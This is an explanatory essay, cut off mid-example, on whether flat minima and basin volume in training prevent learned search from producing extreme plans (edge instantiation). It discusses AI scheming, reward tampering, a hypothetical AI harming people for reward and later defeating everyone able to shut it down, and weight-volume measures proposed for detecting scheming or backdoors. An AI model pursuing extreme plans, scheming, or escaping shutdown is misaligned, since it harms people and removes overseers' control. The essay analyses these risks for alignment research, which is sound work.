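# Learned search in neural networks and extreme outcomes: do flat minima rule out edge instantiation?

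## Extreme plans, network weights and flat minima

Edge instantiation is the tendency of the highest-scoring solution to a goal to be an extreme case that the goal's author did not intend. Researchers disagree about how prone neural networks are to it. Training searches over a network's weights, the adjustable numbers inside it, for a setting that makes few errors. If the trained network makes plans, it runs a second search, over possible plans, for one that scores well on some goal. Either search can end at a point that someone might call extreme. Much of the disagreement is about whether evidence about extreme weights also applies to extreme plans.

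### Edge instantiation

The idea comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher on AI safety, and the usual example grew out of an exchange with the computer scientist Bill Hibbard. Hibbard suggested giving AIs the goal of making humans smile, which a system could learn from pictures of smiling people. Yudkowsky replied that a sufficiently capable system with that goal would fill all the space it could reach with tiny molecular smiley faces. Because matter is limited, the plan that yields the most faces makes each one as small as the definition of a face allows, and nobody had thought to include size in that definition.

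A second example borrows from the story of the sorcerer's apprentice. Someone who wants about four buckets of water in a cauldron tells an artificial agent to fill it, and the agent floods the workplace. In the simplest version, the agent's score rises with the amount of water, so 4,000 buckets score higher than four. If the owner then forbids the agent to move more than 50 kilograms, it stays under the limit by building other machines to bring the water. If the score is instead 1 for four or more buckets and 0 otherwise, extra water earns nothing. The agent can still raise its expected score by building machines that keep refilling the cauldron in case something goes wrong, which increases the probability that the cauldron is full from 99.9% to 99.99%.

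Yudkowsky hypothesizes that simple patches tend to fail because, when one extreme is ruled out, the new maximum sits at another. He argues that an agent that picks the highest-scoring way to fill a cauldron would systematically do something odd, whereas one that picked at random among all the ways would do so only sometimes. His point is not that instructions are ambiguous, and he does not hold that the problem is unsolvable.

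Stuart Russell (2014), in *Of myths and moonshine*, made a similar point about variables. If a system optimizes a function of n variables and the objective depends on only k of them, it "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". For example, suppose a factory has 100 hours to divide between making widgets and inspecting them, and its score is the number of widgets made. The best plan spends no time on inspection, because each hour of inspection takes an hour from production. If inspection took no time from production, it would not affect the score and the optimizer might leave it alone, so Russell's "often" is a necessary qualification. *Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation*, a post on the Alignment Forum, accepts that Russell's remark is likely true where maximizing drives the variables to values they would not take naturally, but notes that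 things might differ where they need only take plausible values. The post's main thesis is that pressure to hold a quantity steady can be dangerous too.

### Weights, training loss and gradient descent

A neural network is a long calculation with adjustable numbers called weights. Its input, such as an image or a stretch of text, is represented as a list of numbers. Each layer multiplies the list by its weights, adds up the results, applies a simple nonlinear function (often replacing negative numbers with zero) and passes the new list to the next layer. Running an input through the layers to get an output is called a forward pass. Weight space is the set of all possible settings of the weights. It has one dimension per weight, so a large language model's weight space has billions of dimensions. A single point in weight space, written θ, specifies one complete network.

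The training loss L(θ) measures the network's error on the training data. Gradient descent reduces it by working out, for every weight, which way is downhill, and taking a small step that way:

θ_new = θ − η ∇L(θ)

Here ∇L is the gradient, the list of slopes, and η is the learning rate, which sets the step size. In practice each step uses a small random batch of examples, which adds noise, and the method is then called stochastic gradient descent, or SGD. Training repeats this step many times. Afterwards the weights stay fixed, and at runtime the network only performs forward passes.

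Modern networks usually have far more weights than they need to fit their training data. Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026) note in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* that countless settings of the weights can bring the training loss to zero, but only some of them generalize, meaning that they also do well on data the network has not seen. SGD routinely finds settings that generalize, and flatness is one proposed explanation.

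### Flat minima, sharp minima and basin volume

A minimum is a point from which no small change in the weights lowers the loss. It is flat if small changes raise the loss only a little, and sharp if they raise it a lot. We can compare two possible losses for a network with a single weight w, 50w² and 0.5w². Both have their minimum at w = 0, where the loss is zero.

| | Loss 50w² (sharp) | Loss 0.5w² (flat) |
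| --- | --- | --- |
| Second derivative | 100 | 1 |
| Where the loss stays under 0.01 | −0.014 to 0.014 | −0.14 to 0.14 |
| Width of that interval | 0.028 | 0.28 |
| Loss after moving w by 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.005 |
| Gradient descent settles if η is below | 0.02 | 2 |

The sharp minimum has 100 times the curvature of the flat one and a tenth of the width, because width is inversely proportional to the square root of curvature. The last row shows how curvature affects training. With a learning rate of 0.1, a step in the flat bowl takes w to 0.9w, so w shrinks toward zero. In the sharp bowl, the same rate takes w to −9w, so each step overshoots by more than the last and training leaves the bowl.

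With N weights, the curvature depends on the direction. The Hessian is the N-by-N matrix of second derivatives, and its eigenvalues are the curvatures along N perpendicular directions. Researchers usually summarize sharpness by the largest eigenvalue or by the trace, which is the sum of all the eigenvalues. The rule in the last row of the table becomes that gradient descent can settle near a minimum only if the learning rate is less than 2 divided by the largest eigenvalue. In *How Does Local Landscape Geometry Evolve in Language Model Pre-Training?*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) prove a version of this rule that covers optimizers which rescale the gradient. They use it to explain why language-model training diverges if the learning rate rises too quickly at the start, when the landscape is sharpest.

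A basin is a connected region of weight space in which the loss is low, and its volume is how much of weight space it fills. Near a minimum with positive eigenvalues λ₁ to λ_N, the region where the loss is within ε of the minimum is roughly an ellipsoid, and its volume follows from the widths:

V ∝ ε^(N/2) / √(λ₁ λ₂ ⋯ λ_N)

The blogger beren uses this formula to argue that SGD ends in flat regions simply because they take up so much more volume. A basin's volume depends on the product of its widths, so modest differences compound. If one basin is ten times wider than another in every direction, it has 100 times the area with two weights and 10^1000 times the volume with a thousand. *Understanding Generalization through Visualizations* (2019) reports that, on a dataset of photographed house numbers, basins around minima that generalized well had at least 10,000 orders of magnitude more volume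 than basins around bad ones, although the widths did not look dramatically different in plots. Any particular network is very unlikely to be found by random sampling. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (Scherlis and Belrose, 2025) estimates the chance that randomly drawn starting weights would behave almost exactly like the trained Pythia 31M, a very small language model, at one in 10^(360 million).

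Such figures are rough. The usual method moves from the minimum in random straight lines until the loss crosses a threshold, then averages the distance raised to the power N. It misses any part of the basin that a straight line from the minimum can't reach without leaving the basin, and one unusually long direction can dominate the average. Scherlis and Belrose find that the basic method's estimate is, with high probability, too small by millions of orders of magnitude, and they improve on it by sampling the flatter directions more heavily. The ellipsoid formula gives an infinite volume if even one eigenvalue is zero. Singular learning theory, a branch of statistics, handles that case by studying how fast the volume shrinks as ε does. The volume scales as ε to some power, which is N/2 when every eigenvalue is positive and smaller when some directions are flat.

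### Why flatness seemed good, and the rescaling objection

The link between flat minima and generalization goes back to Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber, whose paper *Flat Minima* (1997) defines a flat minimum as a large connected region of weight space where the error stays roughly constant. The paper's argument is based on description length. At a flat minimum, one can write each weight down imprecisely and the network still works. In the table above, the sharp minimum needs about one more decimal digit than the flat one. Fewer digits give the network a shorter description, which makes it simpler and therefore less likely to have merely memorized its data.

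Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017) identified a flaw in this argument in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*. Many networks use rectified units, which pass positive numbers through and replace negative ones with zero. Multiplying the weights going into such a unit by a positive number α and dividing the weights coming out of it by α changes the network's sharpness but not the function it computes.

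Two minima can differ in sharpness even when the network computes the same function at both. Consider a network with two weights that multiplies its input by w₁, replaces a negative result with zero, and multiplies by w₂. Suppose we train it on one example, with input 1 and target 1, and loss ½(w₁w₂ − 1)². The settings (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) both give zero loss and the same output for every input. The largest Hessian eigenvalue at such a point is w₁² + w₂², which is 2 at the first setting and 100.01 at the second, so the second minimum is about fifty times sharper. Basin volume doesn't distinguish them either, because both lie in the same low-loss strip along the curve w₁w₂ = 1, which has infinite area. Dinh and colleagues prove for one-hidden-layer rectified networks in general that every non-trivial minimum has an equivalent that is arbitrarily sharp, and that every such minimum lies in a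 low-loss region of infinite volume.

The objection is limited because rescaling in the example can raise the eigenvalue without bound but can never lower it below 2. The construction therefore produces sharp minima that generalize well, but it can't make a sharp minimum that generalizes badly arbitrarily flat while using the network's ordinary weights. Dinh and colleagues can also make minima flatter, but only by redefining the coordinates of weight space.

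Later researchers have tried to measure flatness in ways that rescaling does not change. In *Symmetry-quotient Flatness and Generalization*, Miyagawa (2026) treats all weight settings that are rescalings of one another as a single point and takes the trace of the Hessian on the resulting space. Miyagawa proves that this trace is at most 2B/η if SGD with batch size B and learning rate η is stable near a solution that fits the data exactly. Miyagawa also proves that a small trace limits how much the network's output changes when its input changes slightly. With further assumptions about how well the training data cover the possible inputs, this gives a bound on the error on new data. Scherlis and Belrose measure the volume of a region as the probability that the network's random initialization would land there, which keeps every volume finite.

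### Where the link stands in 2025 and 2026

In *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*, Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025) distinguish two claims that are often conflated in discussions of flatness. The flat minima hypothesis holds that flat minima generalize better. The volume hypothesis, as they define it, holds that gradient descent tends to end in basins of large volume. A later argument about safety relies on the volume hypothesis.

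The evidence on the first claim has become mixed. Much of the recent work uses grokking, in which a network memorizes its training examples, stays near chance on unseen ones for a long time, and then fairly abruptly starts getting them right. Han and colleagues reported in 2025 that networks pushed away from flat solutions generalized much later, and *An accurate flatness measure to estimate the generalization performance of CNN models* (2026) cites this result as support for the view that flatness may be necessary. Harwani (2026), in *Do Flatter Minima Drive Better Generalization?*, found evidence against the claim. He trained small transformers on addition modulo 97 and 113 with sharpness-aware minimization, a method that penalizes the worst loss within a small radius of the current weights. The networks reached much flatter solutions but continued to memorize. Weight decay, which shrinks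 the weights a little at every step, did produce generalization, and adding sharpness-aware minimization to it brought the transition up to four times sooner, measured in passes over the data. Harwani also constructs two solutions to a toy problem, one with a separate unit for each training example and one with units shared by many examples, and proves that their Hessian traces are equal. Given enough examples, the size of the weights distinguishes the two solutions.

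*A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima* (Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis, 2025) compares image classifiers trained with and without common aids to generalization, such as weight decay and altered copies of the training images. Networks trained with these aids often ended in sharper minima and did better on new images, even when sharpness was measured in ways designed to withstand rescaling. The pattern varied across settings, and among networks trained without the aids, flatter minima still went with a smaller gap between training and test performance. *Flat Minima and Generalization* (2025) proves that, even on some convex problems, a sharpness-aware version of gradient descent reaches a flat minimum that generalizes worse than the solution ordinary gradient descent finds. Guarantees that flat minima generalize well exist mostly for narrow cases. *Flatness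 and Generalization* (2026) lists two-layer rectified networks and diagonal networks as the settings where one main family of bounds applies, and notes that those bounds remain sensitive to rescaling.

People have used the idea anyway. *Flat-RLVR* (2026) applies sharpness-aware training to the reinforcement learning stage of language models and describes this as a first.

The volume hypothesis has held up somewhat better. Fan and colleagues trained networks on 1%, 10% and 100% of MNIST, a set of 60,000 handwritten digits, and found that all three were minima of the loss computed from the 1% alone. The network trained on the small sample was in by far the largest basin and generalized worst, while the better networks were in small, sharp basins that training on the small sample never found. This counts against the first hypothesis and fits the volume hypothesis. But in two other tasks, including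 modular arithmetic, the basin that training found was smaller than the alternatives. Fan and colleagues suggest that many small basins might together have a large volume, which their method would not detect.

A more direct test is to ignore gradients, draw weights at random until they fit the training data, and see how well the resulting network generalizes. If volume alone explains generalization, random drawing should do as well as SGD. Earlier experiments disagreed on whether it does, and Pakman and colleagues suspected that dataset size was the reason. For networks with weights of +1 or −1, they used a sampling method from statistical physics to estimate how many weight settings reach each combination of training and test accuracy, with 30, 300 and 600 training images. The advantage of gradient descent over random drawing generally shrank as the training set grew. These datasets are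 tiny by current standards, and the networks had at most about 150,000 weights.

Zhou and colleagues tracked sharpness in language models of 93 and 170 million weights during pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. Sharpness was very high just after the first step and then fell steeply, the opposite of what earlier work on small networks had found. Later in training, the noise in the gradient mattered most. Small batches led to wider basins, while large batches led to deeper ones with lower loss.

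### Learned search and mesa-optimizers

The other search in the dispute is learned search, a procedure that a network acquires in training and later uses, while it runs, to work out a plan for a given goal and situation. The standard vocabulary comes from *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019), which calls a system an optimizer if it searches internally through a set of possibilities, such as outputs, plans or strategies, for those that score high on an objective "explicitly represented within the system". Gradient descent fits this definition because it searches over weights for low loss, and so does a planning program that predicts the results of possible plans and picks a good one.

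Most things that serve a purpose do not run a search themselves. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle very well, but it was the designer who searched for a good shape. Hubinger and colleagues treat ordinary image classifiers the same way, since training has optimized them but they do not in general optimize anything. If training does produce a network that runs a search, they call the training process the base optimizer and the network a mesa-optimizer, with "mesa" intended as the opposite of "meta". The term refers to the whole network and the kind of algorithm it runs, not to a separate agent inside it.

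The definition concerns what happens inside the network, and behaviour alone may not show whether a network meets it. On AXRP, a podcast about AI safety research, Hubinger explained this choice by saying that two networks can act identically throughout training, one by following rules of thumb and the other by searching, and then act differently in new situations.

A mesa-optimizer's own objective, the mesa-objective, can also differ from the training objective. In the paper's example, training rewards an agent for reaching the door of a maze, and every door is red. An agent that searches for routes to doors earns the same reward as one that searches for routes to red things. In a maze with blue doors and red objects that are not doors, the first agent goes to a door and the second goes to a red object, and both still navigate competently.

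The two scores are therefore separate quantities even when they agree. The training loss scores the weights, and flatness, the Hessian and basin volume all describe how that loss varies as the weights change. The mesa-objective scores plans while the weights stay fixed. Hubinger and colleagues warned that a network performing search its programmers didn't intend might take "extremal actions" in trying to maximize its objective. This danger concerns plans and closely resembles edge instantiation. They added that the conditions under which training produces such networks were very poorly understood.

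## The case that gradient descent does not reach extreme solutions

According to the reachability argument, extreme solutions are no threat because gradient descent cannot reach the weights that produce them. The parts of this argument come from different people, most of whom were arguing about something else. The strongest form of the argument follows.

1. Volume: gradient descent tends to end in low-loss regions that fill a lot of weight space, and extreme solutions are isolated optima that fill almost none of it.
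2. Exploration: when a network learns from reward, training reinforces only what the network has tried, and the network will not hit on a long, precise exploit by chance.
3. Punishment: developers shut down or retrain a system that takes partial steps toward a catastrophic strategy, so training never arrives at the complete strategy.
4. So training practically never ends at the weights of an extreme solution.
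5. A network can bring about an extreme outcome only if training has ended at such weights.
6. So trained networks practically never bring about extreme outcomes.

Volume, exploration and punishment are separate premises, though people often conflate them, and each can fail while the others hold. Volume depends on the shape of the loss, exploration on the experience that a learning agent collects, and punishment on the people who oversee the agent. For example, a language model learning to predict text doesn't choose what it reads, so the exploration premise doesn't apply to that stage of its training.

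### Large basins and an optimum that training never finds

The clearest case of an unreachable optimum comes from a very small network. Gamst and Walker (2017), in *The energy landscape of a simple neural network*, set the weights of a network by hand and then tried to train other networks of the same size to copy its output. The network had one input, one output, five hidden layers of five units each, and 136 weights. In each layer, two units helped produce a rapidly oscillating sawtooth and the other three helped produce a smooth, slowly varying curve. The network's output was the sum of the sawtooth and the curve. The hand-set weights had zero loss, so a perfect solution existed.

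Gamst and Walker trained 320,000 networks on this task, half using gradient descent with momentum and half using Adadelta, a variant that adapts its step sizes. None reached the perfect solution. The typical network learned the smooth curve but not the sawtooth, and tens of thousands of extra training steps made little difference.

The loss along paths between the trained networks and the perfect solution suggests why. It was nearly flat, with small bumps, until it dropped steeply close to the perfect solution, so the gradient elsewhere gave almost no information about where that solution was. Most of the trained networks were about 10 units away from it in weight space. In 136 dimensions, a ball of radius 10 has 10^136 times the volume of a ball of radius 1, and Gamst and Walker put the chance of starting training close enough to reach the perfect solution at essentially zero.

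A larger network can learn the sawtooth, and the paper claims only that a network big enough to represent a function may be too small to learn it. The result may therefore not carry over to modern networks, which have more weights than they need. The solution that training failed to reach was also extreme only in that its output was very jagged. An output can be extreme without being jagged. For example, a network that always orders the largest possible quantity of water computes a constant, which is about as smooth as a function can be.

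The evidence for the volume premise in more ordinary networks comes largely from Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, who compared two probabilities. One is the chance that SGD, starting from random weights, ends at a network computing the function f, given that it fits the training set S. The other is the chance that weights drawn at random compute f, given that they fit S. For any f that fits the data, Bayes' rule gives the second as

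P_B(f|S) = P(f) / P(S)

where P(f) is the chance that random weights compute f and P(S) is the chance that they fit the training set at all. Since P(S) is the same for every f, the comparison between two functions depends only on how much of weight space each one fills, weighted by the distribution from which the starting weights come. If SGD gives similar probabilities, then volume explains most of where it ends up.

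In their main experiment, Mingard and colleagues taught networks to tell odd handwritten digits from even ones using 10,000 images. They identified each function by how it labelled 100 further images, which leaves about 10^30 possible functions. They trained a million networks with SGD and drew a million samples from a Gaussian process, a statistical model that approximates very wide random networks. The same few tens of functions made up 90% of the probability under both methods. The two probabilities for each of these functions usually agreed within a factor of ten, while the average probability across all possible functions is about 10^-30. The SGD-trained networks mislabelled 1.88% of the further images, and the Gaussian process samples mislabelled 1.61%. The probabilities also agreed, slightly less closely, for clothing photographs and film reviews. Optimizer and batch size had measurable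 but secondary effects.

This is good evidence that volume matters, but it is coarse. A million training runs are too few to distinguish a function with a probability of one in a billion from one that never occurs, and Mingard and colleagues could only conjecture how SGD treats functions with many errors. Their method also counts two networks as the same if they agree on 100 images, so it would not distinguish a network that did something drastic in one rare situation outside those images from one that didn't.

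Work from 2025 and 2026 has made the volume premise weaker and more conditional. Scherlis and Belrose distinguish a strong version, in which training samples weights exactly as Bayes' rule would, from a weaker one, in which only the total chance of ending in each basin follows its volume. They think the strong version is probably false for real networks. Pakman and colleagues' experiments on networks with weights of +1 or −1 show how far gradient descent can depart from random sampling. With 30 training images of digits, one of their networks classified 28.5% of test images correctly under random sampling and 58.7% under gradient descent. With 600 images, the figures were 75.0% and 88.5%. When data were scarce, gradient descent regularly reached solutions that volume alone would make very unlikely. Those solutions happened to be better ones, but it would still have been wrong to infer from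 their small volume that training would not reach them.

*Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (2025) proves a similar result for matrix factorization, a simplified kind of network that theorists use as a testbed. When such a network is wide compared with its depth, settings that generalize well do not make up most of the volume of settings that fit the data, and good generalization requires gradient descent.

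Better support for the premise comes from networks deliberately trained to perform badly. Scherlis and Belrose trained an image classifier with 3.4 million weights to do well on its training data and badly on a separate set of images. It ended in a smaller region of weight space than a normally trained classifier. They could detect the difference using only training images on which the two networks behaved alike, and they hope such measurements might eventually reveal scheming or hidden backdoors. Fan and colleagues found that adding wrongly labelled examples, amounting to about 3% of the training set, was enough to make the resulting basins noticeably smaller. Bad solutions of this sort do seem to fill less of weight space than good ones. But these solutions are bad because they misclassify images, and none of these studies measures the volume of networks that plan or act in extreme ways.

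Training can also reach a particular network whose volume is small. It produced Pythia 31M, even though randomly drawn weights would practically never match that model's behaviour. The relevant comparison is between the combined volumes of all the weights that produce each behaviour.

That comparison changes with the training data. Fan and colleagues found that adding data shrinks almost every basin, but the large ones shrink faster. Solutions that training never finds on a small dataset can therefore have relatively large basins on a bigger one, where training does find them. So evidence that certain weights are out of reach applies only to the task and data that produced it.

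### Exploits that a network never tries

The exploration premise needs no facts about basins. In reinforcement learning, a network acts, receives a reward, and training makes the rewarded actions more likely. The simplest version of the update is

change in θ ∝ R(τ) ∇ log p(τ)

where τ is a sequence of actions that the network actually took, p(τ) is the probability the network gave it, and R(τ) is the reward that followed. A sequence that the network never took contributes nothing, however large its reward would have been.

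Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, illustrates this with AlphaStar, a system that learned to play the video game StarCraft. Suppose that a glitch would give AlphaStar a million units of reward for performing 300 precise actions in order. Training can't reinforce this sequence until AlphaStar has completed it, and Turner argues that this would not happen in any realistic amount of time. The chance of completing the sequence is 10^-300 if the network has a 10% chance of choosing the right action at each step, and about 2 in 100 trillion if it has a 90% chance.

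More training may not help, because it concentrates a network on strategies that already work, and the chance of finding the glitch may shrink as training continues. Turner suggested this without checking the mathematics, but it could be true. For example, if the chance halves with every round, the total chance over unlimited rounds is at most twice the chance in the first round.

Turner argued against the claim that training selects for agents that maximize reward. He pointed out that trained agents often get less reward than they could. Early Atari-playing networks died in their games, and even AlphaZero, which taught itself chess, presumably doesn't play perfectly. In the same discussion, he still gave about a 60% chance that agents would make at least some of their decisions for the sake of reward, but only a 2–5% chance that they would decide mainly by something that closely tracks it.

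The AlphaStar example depends mostly on the length of the exploit. If an exploit takes three actions, each with a 10% chance, the network will perform it about once in every thousand attempts, and training will then reinforce it. The argument also assumes that the network finds things by trying them. Turner discussed an agent that has always earned 1 unit of reward for raspberries and now faces a maze with a blueberry worth 100. He argued that an agent that could foresee how the blueberry would change its preferences might stay out of the maze and so never receive the update. A critic answered that an agent with that much foresight would also foresee the reward, and predicted that EfficientZero, a system that plans using a learned model of its environment, would get the blueberry.

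A further weakness matters more for safety. If a network never tries an exploit, training never penalizes it. If the network later came across the opportunity, its behavior would depend on how it generalizes from other experience, which the exploration premise doesn't cover.

### Deletion valley

The punishment premise comes from an essayist on the Effective Altruism Forum who argues that advanced AIs will not be "fanatical" maximizers, systems that pursue one fixed goal to its global maximum by any means. The essayist imagines a system that runs a paint factory and occasionally tries random new strategies. One day it cuts off a security guard's arm and finds that this produces red liquid. It does the same to several other people, and the owners delete it.

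Suppose we plot the reward that such a system eventually receives against the harm it does. The plot has a small peak where minor, hidden harms increase the reward. With more harm, the reward drops into what the essayist calls "deletion valley", where people notice the harm and shut the system down. The reward then rises to a second, enormous peak, where the system has defeated everyone who could stop it. A process that improves by trial and error can't cross the valley, because each version that enters it is shut down before a later version can build on it.

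The essayist explicitly assumes that AI capabilities grow fairly slowly and that taking over the world is hard. Without these assumptions, a system might jump from one side of the valley to the other. The essayist also expects what a system learns on the near side to persist once a takeover becomes possible. A learned rule against killing more than some number of people is simpler than the same rule with an exception for killing everyone, so training is more likely to produce it. This last step is a guess about how networks generalize and does not follow from the valley itself.

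Much of edge instantiation happens where no valley separates ordinary behaviour from the extreme plan. In the earlier example of the widget factory, each hour the system takes from inspection raises its score, so the score rises steadily all the way to the extreme plan of no inspection. Punishment prevents this only if somebody notices the faulty widgets and blames the system for them. The essayist accepts that this kind of problem can occur, and expects systems to be "a little nefarious" because nobody can specify human values exactly. The essayist also warns that a dictator or a greedy company might reward harmful behaviour instead of punishing it.

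The essay's most important concession is that one part of an AI could come to answer the question "How do I maximise G?", where G is the training goal, while another part carries out the answer. It then argues that such a design would lose out to less single-minded ones. For example, a moderate system asked for the most appealing colour for a shopfront gives a good answer in a few days, while the maximizer spends a year finding a shade that is 2% better. A maximizer that is also plotting a takeover has less effort to spare for its job. These are reasons to think that a maximizer would be inefficient, but they do not show that training cannot reach one, and they get weaker as search takes less time and computation.

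### Counting arguments and inductive bias

A network's inductive bias is its tendency to learn some functions rather than others when both fit the training data. In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Belrose and Pope (2024) use this idea to attack an argument about scheming, which means behaving well in training in order to pursue other aims later. Joe Carlsmith, an AI safety researcher, pointed out that many goals would give an AI a reason to scheme, while an AI that performs well without scheming needs fairly specific goals. On this argument, there are "more" schemers, other things being equal, so we should expect training to produce one.

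Belrose and Pope reply with a parody of the counting argument. Suppose a network learns to add four-digit numbers from 992 examples. There are 100 million possible pairs of numbers and 19,999 possible sums, so the number of functions from pairs to sums is 19,999 to the power of 100 million. Nearly all the functions that fit the examples get almost every other sum wrong. By the counting argument, the network should fail on new problems, but networks trained on this task do generalize.

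SGD can avoid bad solutions even when they are nearby. Belrose and Pope cite an experiment by Tom Goldstein and colleagues in which SGD reached a classifier with 98.5% accuracy on test images. Nearby in weight space were many solutions that fitted the training images almost perfectly but scored below 53% on the test, where guessing would score 50%. SGD did not end at any of them. This supports the claim that training avoids bad solutions, though it doesn't fit the idea that they are safe to ignore because they are far away.

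They also list reasons to think that inductive bias works against scheming in particular. Networks tend to learn functions whose output changes little when the input changes a little, whereas a schemer has to change its behaviour sharply on a subtle cue that nobody is watching. Deep networks also behave somewhat like collections of shallower ones, which would have trouble with long chains of if-then reasoning. Both points are made briefly, and neither applies easily to edge instantiation, because an agent can overfill a cauldron openly in training and afterwards without changing its behaviour.

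Turner quotes their draft at length in *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* and agrees that the counting argument provides approximately no evidence. Carlsmith is less persuaded. He imagines a town with a thousand Chinese restaurants, a hundred Mexican ones and one Indian one. If all we know about Bob is that he ate out on Saturday, Carlsmith thinks we should assign a high probability to his having eaten Chinese food. He thinks that learning a similar count failed to predict what Bob did on another evening should not change that probability much. Carlsmith agrees that direct evidence about inductive bias would quickly outweigh any count, but notes that a bias toward simplicity might favour schemers, because a schemer's goal can be very simple.

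A later post, *counting arguments in ai safety*, takes a position between the two. It uses Bertrand's paradox, which asks how likely a random chord of a circle is to be longer than the side of an equilateral triangle inscribed in the circle. The answer is 1/3 if we choose the chord's endpoints at random, 1/2 if we choose a point along a radius, and 1/4 if we choose the chord's midpoint, so the result of a count depends on what we count. The post still treats counting arguments as some evidence, but weaker evidence the further the counted space is from how training works.

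The volume premise meets that standard fairly well. It is also a counting argument, but it counts settings of the weights, and training begins by drawing weights at random. Counts of possible goals have no such connection to training. So one can consistently reject Carlsmith's count and accept the volume premise, which is roughly Belrose's position.

### From unreached weights to unreached outcomes

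One critic of Turner objected that even if training does miss the most extreme solutions, that is no reason to expect a safe result. Reinforcement learning algorithms are designed to achieve high reward, and if a system would be dangerous when its training worked perfectly, it would be odd for errors in training to make it safe. The critic compared this to hoping that a rocket will reach the Moon because of the errors in our equations rather than in spite of them.

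Another researcher partly defended Turner with the case of an agent that never happens to tamper with its own reward signal. Such an agent might avoid tampering once it understood the possibility, much as many people avoid addictive drugs that they know to be pleasant. The critic replied that this only exchanges one failure for another, because nothing in the scenario selects for the result that people want. The critic's general point seems right. The reachability argument rules out some solutions, but a separate argument has to show that the remaining ones are good. The volume evidence gives some support for that, since it suggests that the remaining solutions generalize well, but it comes from tests on new data that closely resembled the training data.

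The argument has another gap in its fifth step, the claim that a network can bring about an extreme outcome only if training ended at the weights of an extreme solution. An example that Belrose and Pope give for a different purpose shows why this is doubtful. They imagine a hospital planning system in which a language model proposes N plans, a classifier estimates how likely each one is to lead to a malpractice lawsuit, and the system picks the plan with the lowest estimate. They argue that raising N would produce plans that exploit the classifier's errors, not scheming. One such plan would tell staff to clean the operating room constantly and never perform the surgery.

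Never operating is an extreme way to avoid lawsuits and a clear case of edge instantiation, but the weights behind it need not be unusual. Both networks could sit in broad, ordinary basins, and their weights stay the same while N grows and the chosen plan gets stranger. The evidence about volume, exploration and punishment concerns which weights training reaches. Using it to rule out extreme outcomes requires a further argument about what the network computes after training.

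## The case that ordinary weights can compute extreme plans

The usual reply to the reachability argument is to reject its fifth step, the claim that an outcome can be extreme only if training ended at the weights of an extreme solution. A trained network computes a function from situations to plans. If that function includes a step that picks the highest-scoring plan available, the plan can be extreme even though the weights are ordinary and the loss around them is flat. The reply applies only to networks that contain such a step, and identifying them requires evidence from inside real networks.

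### Extreme weights and extreme outcomes

Hubinger and colleagues describe the two searches with a pair of formulas:

θ* = argmax_θ E[O_base(π_θ)]

π_θ = argmax_π E[O_mesa(π | θ)]

Argmax means the choice that gives the highest value, E is an average over situations, and π is a policy, a rule for what to do in each situation. The upper formula describes training on the objective O_base, and the lower one describes the trained network's own search, which uses the mesa-objective O_mesa. θ is constant in the lower formula, so flatness and basin volume do not determine how extreme the chosen policy is.

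The two searches can also differ in how well they work. A chess program with badly tuned piece values still plays the move that those values rank highest among those it examines. Similarly, a network can have mediocre weights and still pick the best plan by its own mediocre standard. Turner's observation that trained agents often earn less reward than they could is therefore weak evidence about how strongly they pursue whatever goals they have. The formulas assume that the network finds the optimal policy, but a real network has limited computation and would miss plans that take too long to find.

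Yudkowsky argues that a single maximizing stage anywhere in an agent's thinking can lead to an extreme plan, even if the final decision doesn't maximize anything. Suppose an agent accepts any plan with at least a 99.9% chance of filling the cauldron. Flooding the room passes that test, and so does adding four buckets and shutting down. Which plan the agent carries out may then depend on which one it considers first. If the part of the agent that suggests plans ranks them by some other measure, such as how little disk space they use, flooding might come out on top. This makes an extreme plan possible but not necessarily likely, since saving disk space might just as easily favour the four buckets.

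The maximizing step can even lie outside the network. In *Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth*, the blogger Veedrac imagines a language model that answers questions well but has no goals, keeps no memory between answers, and can do only about ten seconds' worth of human thought in each forward pass. A user asks for the best way to get lots of paperclips by tomorrow, and the model suggests two online shops. When the user asks for a better way, the model writes a short program that prompts a copy of the model for a list of ideas, has it write code for each idea, and runs all the code. Nobody trained the model to give this answer, but Veedrac argues that training made it good at answering questions, and the program is a good answer to this one.

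Veedrac then imagines what might happen if the user ran the program. Copies of the model repeatedly rewrite the program until it becomes a powerful optimizer for paperclips, although every forward pass still uses the same weights. Veedrac contrasts this with Yudkowsky's emphasis on search. In the story, search happens during training and again as a result of the model's answer, but the model itself need not search. The story is an illustration, not evidence, and it depends on every step in a long chain of improvements working. The hospital planner in Belrose and Pope's example has a similar structure without the far-fetched part, since it just puts an ordinary model inside a loop that picks the best of its outputs.

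### A planner with three variables

A small example shows how flat directions in the loss can lead to extreme plans. Suppose that a planner runs a factory by setting three quantities, each between 0 and 1. The first two, x₁ and x₂, are the output of two products, and x₃ is the share of safety checks that the staff carry out. A plan x = (x₁, x₂, x₃) is then a point in a cube. The network has three weights and scores each plan as

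w·x = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃

The planner picks the plan with the highest score. Each term depends on only one quantity, so the planner sets x₁ to 1 if w₁ is positive and to 0 if w₁ is negative, and sets the other quantities the same way. If no weight is zero, the chosen plan is one of the cube's eight corners.

People's true values are (1, 0.8, 5), which means that they care most about the safety checks. The best plan is (1, 1, 1), worth 6.8. To teach the network these values, we show people pairs of plans, a and b, and train it to predict which one they prefer. A standard model for this gives the probability that they prefer a as

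P(a preferred to b) = σ(w·a − w·b)

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into a probability. But the factory has always carried out all its checks, so x₃ = 1 in every training plan. The difference in scores is then

w·a − w·b = w₁(a₁ − b₁) + w₂(a₂ − b₂) + w₃(1 − 1)

and w₃ cancels. The loss is exactly flat along w₃, with no slope and no curvature. If people's choices follow the model, enough comparisons will bring w₁ to about 1 and w₂ to about 0.8, while w₃ stays wherever it started.

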